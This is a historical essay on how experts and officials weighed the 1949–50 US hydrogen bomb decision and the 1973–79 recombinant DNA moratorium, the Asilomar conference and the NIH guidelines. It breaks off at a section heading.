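The six argued that a weapon of that size would inevitably kill vast numbers of civilians and, because its power had no limit, might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviets built and used one anyway, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The six also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

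Fermi and Rabi used even harsher language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was milder. They wanted the president to declare that starting such a programme was wrong on principle and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country close to having a Super would have to test it, and the United States would very probably detect the test.

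The two groups therefore differed over what to do if the Soviets went ahead. The six would still abstain, while Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States might then have to build the bomb. *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), finds both positions badly argued. Fermi and Rabi also believed that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, so they needed to explain why a Soviet Super would make an American one necessary. Nobody explained why the committee, which had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, now wanted to stop it.

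The eight opinions were also not independent. Lilienthal's diary records that on Saturday Conant was "flatly against" the weapon, Fermi favoured exploring it, and Rabi completely disagreed with Conant. By Sunday Fermi and Rabi had signed the page of the report that opposed the weapon most fiercely. Nine days earlier Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon, and he later attributed his change of position to Conant's influence. According to the commission's official history, Lilienthal thought that without Conant the committee might well have favoured the Super. By Goldman's rule about experts who follow one another, the members' agreement was much weaker evidence than eight separate judgments would have been. The absent ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the country putting great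 effort into the Super but could not conclude that it should not do so.

### The case for building it

The best argument for the Super did not depend on anyone wanting the weapon. Teller told Fermi in 1945 that if the development was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". He argued that Americans could decide only whether they too would have the weapon when somebody else did.

On 10 October the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez gave Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, another reason to expect a Soviet effort. They told him that the Soviets would struggle to match the United States in ordinary atomic bombs and so had every incentive to reach the Super first. They also said that for the first time they feared America might lose a war. They had no direct evidence of a Soviet programme, but nobody had evidence against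 one either. Los Alamos had planned on the Soviets having no atomic bomb before 1952. John Manley, its associate director, who later opposed the Super, told colleagues that they knew too little about Soviet work to assume any timetable.

McMahon attacked the moral argument in a long letter to Truman. By his figures, the Allied raids on Hamburg had killed 135,000 people, a single fire raid on Tokyo 85,000 and the Hiroshima bomb 65,000. He saw no moral line between one Super that might scorch 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that might do the same. This was hard for the advisers to answer because they had just recommended working towards a larger stock of fission bombs. DuBridge replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, that was no reason to make it worse. Conant held that there were "grades of morality". Neither reply establishes where the line falls, though the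 advisers could fairly say that 143 bombs are a limited number, while the Super could be made indefinitely larger.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to find out whether the weapon would work, but they did not ask for a crash programme. They thought the cost, $100–200 million, would not interfere much with other military projects. In their view, the weapon might deter a war and would give commanders more options if one came. They said they did not intend to destroy cities as an end in itself, and that war itself was immoral and the blame fell on whoever started it. Above all, they held that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They also argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it.

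DuBridge tried to measure how much the Super would add. He estimated that each one would use the fissionable material of four ordinary bombs, plus tritium (a rare, heavier form of hydrogen) that took as much reactor time to make as four more. Making one Super would mean giving up eight atomic bombs, and about thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, he reckoned that the Super was two or three times cheaper for the area it destroyed. The Joint Chiefs also thought it would be more efficient, so on this point the two sides disagreed mostly about how much the saving mattered.

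### A commission that agreed on the facts

On 9 November Lilienthal (1949), as chairman, sent Truman the commissioners' memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. All five commissioners accepted a list of technical premises. The Super had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years. The Soviets could probably build one in about the same time as the United States. Americans should be able to detect the first Soviet test. By 1956 Supers might not add much to the area of the Soviet Union that the United States could destroy. About ten explosions might dangerously pollute the whole atmosphere, and the commissioners hoped to have a tentative answer on this shortly.

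Despite agreeing on all this, the commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to build the Super with the agreement of the defence department. The commissioners agreed on the odds of success but disagreed about whether the weapon would make the country safer, so more physics research would not have united them.

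In a written exchange with Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, Strauss tried to find the question their disagreement depended on. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could build a Super and might try to. Asked whether America could do without one, he wrote "I don't know", and asked in return whether America could live with the international situation it had helped to create. Strauss labelled the page "oversimplification". They next needed to work out what a Super would let the Soviets do, but the exchange ended before they did.

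Lilienthal attached his own views to the memorandum. He found no basis for believing that the Super would add to American strength, and some reason to think it would reduce it. If the country went ahead, he thought, much of the world would conclude that it had given up on peace and resigned itself to war. He worried most about the effect at home, where he believed people already saw atomic bombs as a cheap and easy answer to security problems. He expected the Super to start "another costly cycle of misconception and illusion". York quotes him as saying that the country was relying on a depreciating asset and that going ahead with the Super would help to hide this. His objection was mainly about strategy and would have held even if the Super were certain to work.

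### Three officials and seven minutes

On 19 November Truman asked three officials for a recommendation. Lilienthal opposed the weapon and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson favoured it, so the recommendation depended on Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the Super in public, because a senator had mentioned it on television and a newspaper had reported the remark.

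McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb*, a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman's naval aide had suggested giving the three men a staff of people like Oppenheimer, Conant and George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner. Instead each agency supplied its own staff. The Pentagon's representatives kept quiet until their superiors had agreed on a position. The commission's representatives asked what the military would use the weapon for and got slow answers. Because of secrecy, even Kennan, who was advising Acheson on the Super, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

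The three met on 22 December. Johnson and Lilienthal clashed so badly that Acheson decided to hold no more meetings until he had shuttled between them and worked out a recommendation both could sign. He also consulted Oppenheimer and Conant. An associate remembered Acheson asking, after talking to Oppenheimer, how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The question was reasonable, and Bundy thinks neither scientist ever gave solid grounds for hoping that example would work.

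Other people were reaching the president more directly. McMahon had sent him a 5,000-word case for the Super, and in January Johnson forwarded the Joint Chiefs' paper without waiting for the committee. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the paper made good sense and that he wanted an early report, because stories were appearing in the press. The scientific advisers did not campaign in a comparable way. They had gone home after their October meeting and kept to the secrecy rules, which Rabi later regretted.

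Acheson's committee met for the second and last time on 31 January 1950. The draft recommended that the government find out whether the weapon was feasible, and one clause put off any decision about producing it. Johnson objected to the clause, and Acheson removed it. Acheson also added a review of the country's military and diplomatic policy to satisfy Lilienthal. Lilienthal had hoped such a review would block immediate action, but it would now take place alongside the weapons work. The review led that spring to NSC-68, the government's classic statement of Cold War policy. Lilienthal reluctantly signed the committee's recommendation. Johnson was due to see the president at 12:30 and proposed that they all go, since pressure in Congress was growing quickly.

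Truman did not read the supporting analysis. When Lilienthal began to explain his regrets, Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard the story from Acheson, the president asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

### Deciding without choosing

In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) ordered the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, at a pace to be agreed with the Department of Defense. He told the public even less. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* said that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

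The political scientist Warner Schilling argued in his 1961 article on the decision, subtitled *How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, that Truman took the smallest step that would deal with the immediate pressure and left the larger choices open. The wording supports this, since Truman ordered a study of feasibility rather than the building of an arsenal. Each of the three advisers could find something he wanted in the order. Johnson had a programme without a clause that might delay production, and Lilienthal had his policy review.

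But the step was bigger than it looked. Foster, the acting secretary of defense, later recalled in a memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, that the same letter had ordered work to begin at once on the bomb's other components and on the means of carrying it. Then on 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations for production, before anyone knew whether a Super could work. He did so partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviets. Officials were alarmed because Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the Super. But Oppenheimer thought that if the Soviets had made any progress from what Fuchs could tell them, they were "marvelous indeed".

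Schilling's phrase therefore describes 31 January well, but not the following six weeks. Acheson had recognised that if scientists showed the weapon to be feasible, production would probably follow quickly. The clause he deleted would have required someone to argue for production later. On 5 February the council of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asked for a new high-level commission to reconsider atomic policy as a whole. Truman's next decision was the March order.

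### The option that nobody developed

Bundy believes Truman was right on the issue as his advisers presented it, but he complains that they offered only two courses, racing ahead or giving up the weapon unilaterally. The United States could also have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear device. The equipment that had detected the Soviet atomic test would have revealed a violation, so the ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet territory, which Stalin would never have allowed. Laboratories could have continued theoretical work. If the Soviets had refused or cheated, Truman could have developed the weapon with much broader support.

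All eight scientific advisers had written that a country could not have a reliable Super without testing it, and all five commissioners accepted that Americans should be able to detect a Soviet test. Fermi and Rabi had combined these two points in their annex. The commission told Truman, in one sentence of its memorandum, that two advisers wanted to make American restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge. But Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and no sign that Acheson studied the idea.

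Some supporters of the hydrogen bomb might have listened to a proposal to negotiate with the Soviets. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach them before building it, though with a wider system of controls in mind. McMahon thought the United States should offer to give up the weapon in exchange for a just and enforceable agreement. In a poll around the time of Truman's announcement, 73% supported building the bomb and 18% opposed it, but about half also preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68% wanted to try that first, though most expected it to fail.

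Bundy admits that he worked out the details of his test ban partly with hindsight and that Stalin might have rejected it. He argues more convincingly that a committee that met twice, and whose staff stuck to their own agencies' business, was unlikely to produce an idea that combined physics with diplomacy. He also blames polarisation. Oppenheimer, disgusted by the lobbying of Teller, Lawrence and Strauss, may have found it easier to oppose them outright than to look for a third course that gave them the research they wanted.

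### The first design fails

Everyone in the 1949 debate had Teller's original design in mind. A conference at Los Alamos had judged it workable in 1946, and according to a summary written at the time, simple changes would fix any faults. Some physicists had doubts about the people making these judgments. In 1947 Fermi told his fellow advisers that the work needed a theorist as able as Teller but with "a high degree of pessimism" about whether such devices were possible. The programme had no such theorist until the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam took up the problem.

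In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 that stayed secret until about 1980, Hans Bethe (1982) explains that the design posed two problems. Teller believed that he had an answer to one of them, and Los Alamos prepared a test of it. The other seemed under control because of calculations made in 1946. In 1950 Ulam began checking part of that work on his own initiative, and he and his colleague Cornelius Everett soon found that the calculations were wrong and that the bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium. That summer Ulam and Fermi also found that even if the deuterium ignited, the burning would probably die out.

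This also invalidated the estimates of how many fission bombs would have to be given up to make one hydrogen bomb, since tritium came from the same reactors that made plutonium for fission bombs. In November Dean, by then chairman of the commission, told Congress the number might be 100 or even 150. DuBridge, an opponent of the hydrogen bomb, had guessed eight. By the end of the year Teller had no workable solution, and Bethe describes him as desperate.

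Ulam and Everett made their rough check without a fast computer. Full calculations had to wait for better machines, but someone could probably have made the rough check in the autumn of 1949 if Truman's advisers had asked for it. Bethe thinks the need for this check proves the project was not ready for a crash programme when Teller began to demand one.

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller rescued the project by proposing to use the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel as well as heat it. Teller worked out how to do this with the fission bomb's radiation, and by April he had a new design on paper. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device of this type, code-named Mike, with a force of 10 megatons.

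The advisers had given better than even odds on a weapon within five years, and Los Alamos proved the principle in three. But both they and the enthusiasts had been thinking of a design that failed, and the sceptics had better grounds for doubting it than they knew. The advisers deserve little credit for the forecast, because it came true for reasons they did not foresee. Bethe compares the new idea behind the successful design to the discovery of fission and warns administrators not to expect such miracles elsewhere.

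### Whether waiting would have been safe

Strauss believed that Truman had decided just in time. He argued that if the United States had waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb before starting its own, it might never have had the chance to catch up. York tests this by comparing the two countries' actual programmes.

The Soviets exploded a device that used some fusion fuel on 12 August 1953, nine months after Mike. York counts it as a large bomb but not a true superbomb. It yielded a few hundred kilotons, and its design could not be scaled up without limit. The United States had already tested a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons. The Soviets tested their first superbomb, with a yield of a few megatons, on 23 November 1955.

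York then supposes that the Americans had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice and the Soviets had not held back. In what he calls the worst plausible case, the Soviets still test a superbomb in November 1955. The Americans start their own programme in August 1953, after detecting the Soviet test of a bomb partway to a superbomb. If they take as long as they really did, they test a superbomb in April 1956, five months after the Soviets. York thinks they would probably have been quicker, because by 1953 they had better computers and experience with the booster. Even a lag of several months would have mattered little, since building a large stock of weapons takes years after the first successful test. In the case he considers most likely, the Soviets take until 1957 or 1958, because there is no Mike test to prove that a better design exists and no fallout from it to learn from.

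York's argument is weakest where it assumes that American physicists would have found something like the Teller-Ulam design on schedule. Bethe regards the invention as a stroke of luck, and without it the Americans might have been stuck for years while the Soviets went ahead. However, Ulam came to his part of the idea while studying fission weapons, and the General Advisory Committee had wanted more of that work, so he might have found it anyway. The United States would also have had its large stock of fission bombs. The area a bomb devastates grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so the 10-megaton Mike would devastate only about seven times the area of the 500-kiloton fission bomb. York seems right that delay carried some risk, but not the risk of helplessness that Strauss feared.

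Bundy accepts this "technically, but not politically". He argues that no president could have escaped enormous damage after renouncing the weapon if the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough. This explains Truman's decision well, but it concerns a president's political survival, whereas Strauss had claimed that the country's survival was at stake. It is also a stronger argument against renouncing the weapon unilaterally, as the six advisers wanted, than against asking the Soviets first.

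The historical evidence about Soviet intentions gives the majority annex little support. York wrote in a 1988 introduction to Bethe's essay that the Soviets had begun their thermonuclear programme by 1949, and Bundy found no evidence that they hesitated. Oppenheimer had told Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting that the Soviets would not build the Super if the Americans didn't, but he was probably wrong. The Fermi-Rabi proposal is harder to judge. Bethe thought that the Soviets might well have refused a pledge, but that a refusal would at least have persuaded reluctant American scientists to join the project. Neither government ever raised the matter with the other.

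### Scientists who changed sides

Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists kept changing their views on the hydrogen bomb. Such changes make it harder for an official to weigh one expert's view against another's.

| | June 1945 | September 1945 | 1947–48 | October 1949 to January 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | for | against | for | against, if the Soviets also abstained |
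| Oppenheimer | for | against | for, uneasily | against |
| Lawrence | for | against | little interest | for |
| Arthur Compton | for | against | for | for |
| Teller | for | for | for | for |

In September 1945 Compton wrote on behalf of the first four that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with the hydrogen bomb. Two or three years later Compton wanted America to have it first. In October 1949 Bethe gave Teller the impression that he would join the project, but he refused after talking with a friend about what a war with such bombs would be like. He began consulting on the weapon in 1950, after war broke out in Korea, and hoped to prove it impossible.

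The scientists changed their views mostly in response to Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control, the Soviet test and the Korean War. New evidence about the bomb played little part. An official who had asked the same people for advice in three different years would have got three different answers, and could have predicted only Teller's. It was reasonable for the scientists to change their minds as events unfolded, but it suggests that these were largely judgments about politics, on which physicists had no special authority. When Smyth recommended against the Super to Truman in November 1949, he admitted his "lack of special competence" in such questions and, because of his doubts, allowed for an early review.

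The 1951 design changed minds on technical grounds. Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet", and Bethe quotes a statement from the 1954 hearings on Oppenheimer's security clearance that the advisers would never have opposed the programme if someone had proposed this design in 1949. This was awkward for the moral case, because six of them had written that nobody should ever produce such a weapon, and the new design made it easier to produce. Either their moral objection had depended more on technical doubts than they admitted, or by 1951 they thought they had lost the argument.

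### What the procedure examined

The 1949 debate over the Super combined a technical dispute with a moral and strategic one. Experts disagreed about whether the bomb would work, how soon it could be ready, and how many other weapons the country would have to forgo to build it. They also disagreed about whether having it would make the country safer, and whether it was wrong to build a weapon that could hardly be used except against cities.

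In their secret deliberations, officials barely examined the technical question, because the two sides appeared to agree on it. Both accepted that the odds of success were better than even, so nobody had a reason to revisit the 1946 calculations. If Ulam's results had been available in January, they might not have changed Truman's decision, since the Soviets could still have found a better design. But they would have weakened the case for hurrying and for preparing to produce a weapon that nobody knew how to make.

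Only scientists seriously discussed the moral and strategic dispute, and only for one weekend. The commission had asked them whether a Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs, which was a question for the military. In mid-November the Pentagon's chief liaison with the commission admitted to Manley that analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they would use the weapon, but he expected them to think of uses once they had it. The Joint Chiefs later answered the scientists' moral objections in writing. The Chiefs never had to defend the word "intolerable" in front of Oppenheimer or Fermi, and the six advisers never had to explain to Acheson's committee why Stalin would follow a good example.

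Truman settled the matter by asking whether the Soviets could build the bomb, a point on which Strauss and Smyth had agreed since November. That afternoon Lilienthal informed the General Advisory Committee of the decision. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was like a funeral party, especially when he told the members they were not allowed to talk about the decision.

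## Researchers setting their own rules: recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

In July 1974 a group of American biologists announced in leading journals that some recombinant DNA experiments in their own field might be dangerous, and asked colleagues all over the world to stop doing them. No government had asked the biologists to stop. They made their concerns public, unlike Truman's scientific advisers, who debated the hydrogen bomb in secret and had to keep quiet about it afterwards. Seven months later the biologists and others met at a conference on the Californian coast and agreed on terms for resuming the experiments.

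### Tumour genes in a gut bacterium

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two organisms with an enzyme, joins the pieces and puts them into a bacterium, which copies the joined DNA every time it divides. The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Most biologists believed that K-12 could no longer live outside a laboratory.

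In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. She planned to insert the DNA into bacteria using a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can hold and sometimes pass to one another. By June, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she had isolated a suitable plasmid and shown that she could put it back into *E. coli*.

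That month Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes the call. It is a history by Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and so had a stake in how the story was told. Pollack told Berg to use "a phage that doesn't grow in a bug that grows in your gut" (a phage is a virus that infects bacteria). Berg asked other colleagues, and that autumn he put off the part of the work that used *E. coli*.

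The accident they feared had several steps. A researcher might swallow the bacteria. The bacteria might settle in the gut, or might pass their plasmid to a hardier strain before dying. The viral genes might then enter human cells and, years later, cause cancer. In other versions the bacteria carried a gene for a toxin or for resistance to antibiotics. Nobody could put a probability on any of these steps, but virologists had some evidence about SV40 itself, because it had contaminated early polio vaccine. In January 1973 they reviewed what they knew about several million people who had received that vaccine and found no sign of extra cancers, although they would need a longer follow-up to be sure.

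Participants at the same meeting disagreed about values. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the people who died might have no connection with the work.

Most molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs, and the specialists who had it disagreed about the risk. Roy Curtiss, an authority on *E. coli* at the University of Alabama, sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum in 1974 asking for tighter restrictions than Berg's. Ephraim Anderson, a British doctor who had traced typhoid epidemics, thought the alarm was pompous.

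### A voluntary halt

In June 1973 about 130 scientists attended a Gordon Conference in New Hampshire, one of a series of informal research meetings. Herbert Boyer reported that an enzyme from his laboratory made it easy to join DNA from different sources, and somebody remarked that they could now combine any DNA they liked. Two younger researchers, one of them Edward Ziff, asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. The Spectator (1973) later described Ziff's worry that a harmless bacterium living in people might become able to cause cancer.

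The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour for the problem on the last morning, when many people had already left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study it. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six other biologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for one day in April 1974. Norton Zinder told them that if the group had any guts, "we'd tell people not to do these experiments".

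In a letter published in July, they called for a moratorium (a temporary halt while the risk is examined) on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new plasmids carrying genes for toxins or for antibiotic resistance that the bacteria did not already have. The other would join the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viruses. They asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" experiments with ordinary animal DNA, because the group could not agree on how dangerous those were.

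The moratorium seems to have held. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the listed experiments, and French grant reviewers imposed similar limits. A company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice that it supplied them on the understanding that buyers would respect the letter. British opinion was receptive because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

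Even so, very few people had made the decision. The seven at MIT included no specialist in plasmids, although half the moratorium concerned plasmids. Fredrickson repeats a journalist's account that Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids at Stanford, had asked to join the group and Berg had refused. Cohen then threatened to publish his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign the group's.

*Gene Implantation*, by the radical scientists' organisation Science for the People, complained that the letter came from a small group of research directors. The paper called for five or ten years of slow work on the hazards and argued that the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20. That is hard to accept if the benefits include medicines, since some patients would die during the delay.

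### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The international meeting that the letter had proposed opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, near Monterey. Berg drew up the final invitation list after asking a few colleagues for names. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports 153 participants: 83 American molecular biologists, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The journalists had to stay until the end and publish nothing before then.

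In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, limited the meeting to the hazards of doing the research. Participants would not discuss whether anyone should do the research at all, or how to keep it out of biological weapons. He warned that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. The organisers had invited one of its signers, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. He could not come, and the organisers turned down the younger member he suggested because they wanted senior scientists.

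On the second day, a panel on plasmids proposed sorting experiments into six classes and banning the most dangerous. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared the proposal would become law. Anderson asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

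Some of the evidence that later undid the rules was presented at the meeting. Anderson and his colleague William Smith described experiments suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid panel's report also included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for anyone to think them through. A key question was whether K-12 could spread, or could pass its genes to something that would, but the 150 experts did not stop to settle it during their three days together.

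The clearest dissent from the cautious side came that evening, in the discussion of viruses. Most of the virus panel wanted to resume work under the existing rules for tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wrote a one-man minority report saying that researchers should wait until they had bacteria and carriers that could not survive outside the laboratory. A day later the panel issued a new statement accepting the need for such organisms, and every member signed it.

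On Wednesday night the lawyers explained how a court might hold scientists liable for an accident, and how the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. Many listeners feared liability and regulation more than they had feared the bacteria. The organisers stayed up writing a statement, handed it out in the morning and had until noon to win agreement.

Berg hoped to avoid voting on each paragraph, but Sydney Brenner, a British organiser, forced a vote on a sentence that began "Work should proceed" and ended "the pause is over". It passed overwhelmingly. After a morning of amendments, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. An observer counted about four votes against, three of them from Cohen, Lederberg and Watson. Two others, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, later said they also voted no. Anderson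 voted yes because he had not had time to consider the issues and did not want to be wholly negative. An official can learn rather little about what the voters believed from a lopsided vote taken under those conditions.

### Matching containment to risk

Berg later said that the debate turned when somebody suggested grading the experiments by risk. Participants could not agree on whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but they could agree that monkey DNA was probably riskier than frog DNA and that riskier work needed better containment (physical barriers or weakened organisms that keep a biological agent from escaping). This allowed the less alarmed participants to resume their research with the containment that the more alarmed wanted.

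The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg and four colleagues published in June 1975, set out four levels of containment. NIH later turned them into the laboratory grades P1 to P4.

| Level | Main barriers | An experiment at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (roughly P1) | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
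| Low (roughly P2) | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Putting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate (roughly P3) | Gloves, filters, air that flows inward, weakened bacteria | Putting monkey or tumour-virus DNA into bacteria |
| High (roughly P4) | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making a highly virulent germ resistant to more antibiotics |

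The statement put off a few experiments altogether, including copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

Brenner had promoted the idea of weakened bacteria. Biologists would breed strains of K-12 that needed nutrients found only in the laboratory and that sunlight or bile would kill. NIH called ordinary K-12 with approved carriers EK1, the weakened version EK2, and a version that had also passed tests in animals EK3. For EK2 it wanted no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so even at that rate a one-litre spill would leave

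10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000 survivors.

A spilled millilitre would leave about ten. This is why the rules also limited volumes and kept the physical barriers.

Berg's shelved experiment shows how the scheme worked. Under the Asilomar statement, researchers could put the whole of SV40's DNA into *E. coli* only in a moderate-level laboratory and only with weakened bacteria, much as Lewis had wanted. They could put a purified piece of the virus into ordinary K-12 in the same laboratory if it had been shown to play no part in causing tumours. NIH's stricter 1976 rules required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3, so researchers could use a stronger biological barrier in place of a stronger physical one.

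The scheme depended on a ranking of risks that nobody had measured. The researchers admitted that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They ranked mammal DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to hide viruses able to infect people. This was a sensible guess, but readers could mistake it for a finding once it was written into a table of laboratory grades.

### The NIH guidelines and their critics

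An NIH committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research. All the committee's original members were scientists. The draft rules it produced that summer were widely seen as weaker than the Asilomar statement, and 48 biologists meeting at Cold Spring Harbor signed a protest. A more cautious subcommittee rewrote the draft, and the full committee tightened it in December. In February 1976 Fredrickson put it before a broader panel that included ethicists, students and a judge, and invited groups such as Friends of the Earth to comment.

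NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They bound only the people it funded, though it could cut off funding to anyone who broke them. Singer defended the guidelines in a speech reprinted in the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She reported that scientists had destroyed material made under the Asilomar terms but prohibited by the new rules. She also conceded that, apart from some work with toxins and antibiotic resistance, nobody yet knew whether the experiments could produce a hazardous organism.

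Three eminent scientists thought the guidelines did not address the main dangers. Erwin Chargaff, whose research helped reveal DNA's structure, objected in *Science* in 1976 to using a bacterium that lives in people, and warned that nobody can call back a new form of life. Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at Caltech, had attended Asilomar and came to fear that researchers were breaching a natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms, with effects on evolution that no one could foresee. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, warned of new diseases and new sources of cancer, and took his case to Congress.

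The critics' argument shifted the burden of proof. NIH allowed most experiments under precautions unless there was a particular reason for fear, while the critics wanted evidence of safety before anyone crossed the barrier between bacteria and higher organisms. Sinsheimer claimed that genes do not normally pass between the two groups, which biologists could investigate. Chargaff was right that a release could be irreversible, but only if the organism could survive in the wild, and it was disputed whether E. coli K-12 could.

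The guidelines admitted how little anyone knew, which gave critics something to quote. A speaker in a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) cited their statement that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on". Four months later, the Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* argued the opposing case that most new strains of *E. coli* quickly die out because strains compete fiercely in the gut for food and places to attach. This was a specific claim about the feared mechanism, and specialists in infection could assess it.

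### Falmouth and the polyoma mice

In June 1977 NIH brought such specialists together at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They considered the abilities a bacterium needs to cause an epidemic: surviving outside the body, colonising the gut, resisting the body's defences, doing harm and spreading. These abilities depend on many genes working together, and K-12 had lost several of them. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the experts agreed that K-12 is harmless and that adding recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen.

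Curtiss, who had wanted tighter rules in 1974, spent much of the next three years breeding weakened K-12. In April 1977 he told Fredrickson that he now saw no danger in putting foreign DNA into it, except perhaps to a very careless worker. In December NIH held a public meeting on relaxing the rules. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist who favoured the research, told Carlson and Goldhaber, in *Recombinant DNA*, that even Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and a leading critic, had admitted there was little danger of an epidemic. Davis was reporting a concession by an opponent, so his account deserves some caution. Curtiss's change of mind is strong evidence, because he knew the organism as well as anyone and had publicly taken the opposite position.

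The Falmouth meeting dealt with only part of the original fear, that K-12 could cause an epidemic. Even if it couldn't, the bacterium might still pass a plasmid to a tougher strain before it died, or harm the person who swallowed it.

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, directly tested the danger from polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in rodents. They put its complete DNA into weakened K-12, then fed the living bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. An infected mouse makes antibodies to polyoma, so a blood test would detect even an infection without symptoms. They reported in *Science* in March 1979 that the bacteria carrying the virus on plasmids had not infected the mice with polyoma by either route.

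Some mice did become infected when the team injected them with a phage carrying two copies of polyoma's DNA joined end to end. Rowe and Martin stressed that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. In *Nature* that December, Rosenberg and Simon drew the opposite lesson, that recombinant DNA had given a tumour virus a new way into an animal. Both readings fit the data. The experiment made the feared accident look much less likely than catching the virus, but did not rule it out.

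The historian Susan Wright makes a more serious charge, that scientists designed the test for political effect. She uncovered the transcript of a planning meeting, which the environmental magazine Grist quotes. One participant said that using known pathogens would go "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". These remarks are damaging because a passing result is weaker evidence when the test's designers expected it.

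*Science* published the team's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979, and the critics' article in *Nature* discussed the findings. Grist therefore goes too far in writing that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal.

### Why the rules loosened

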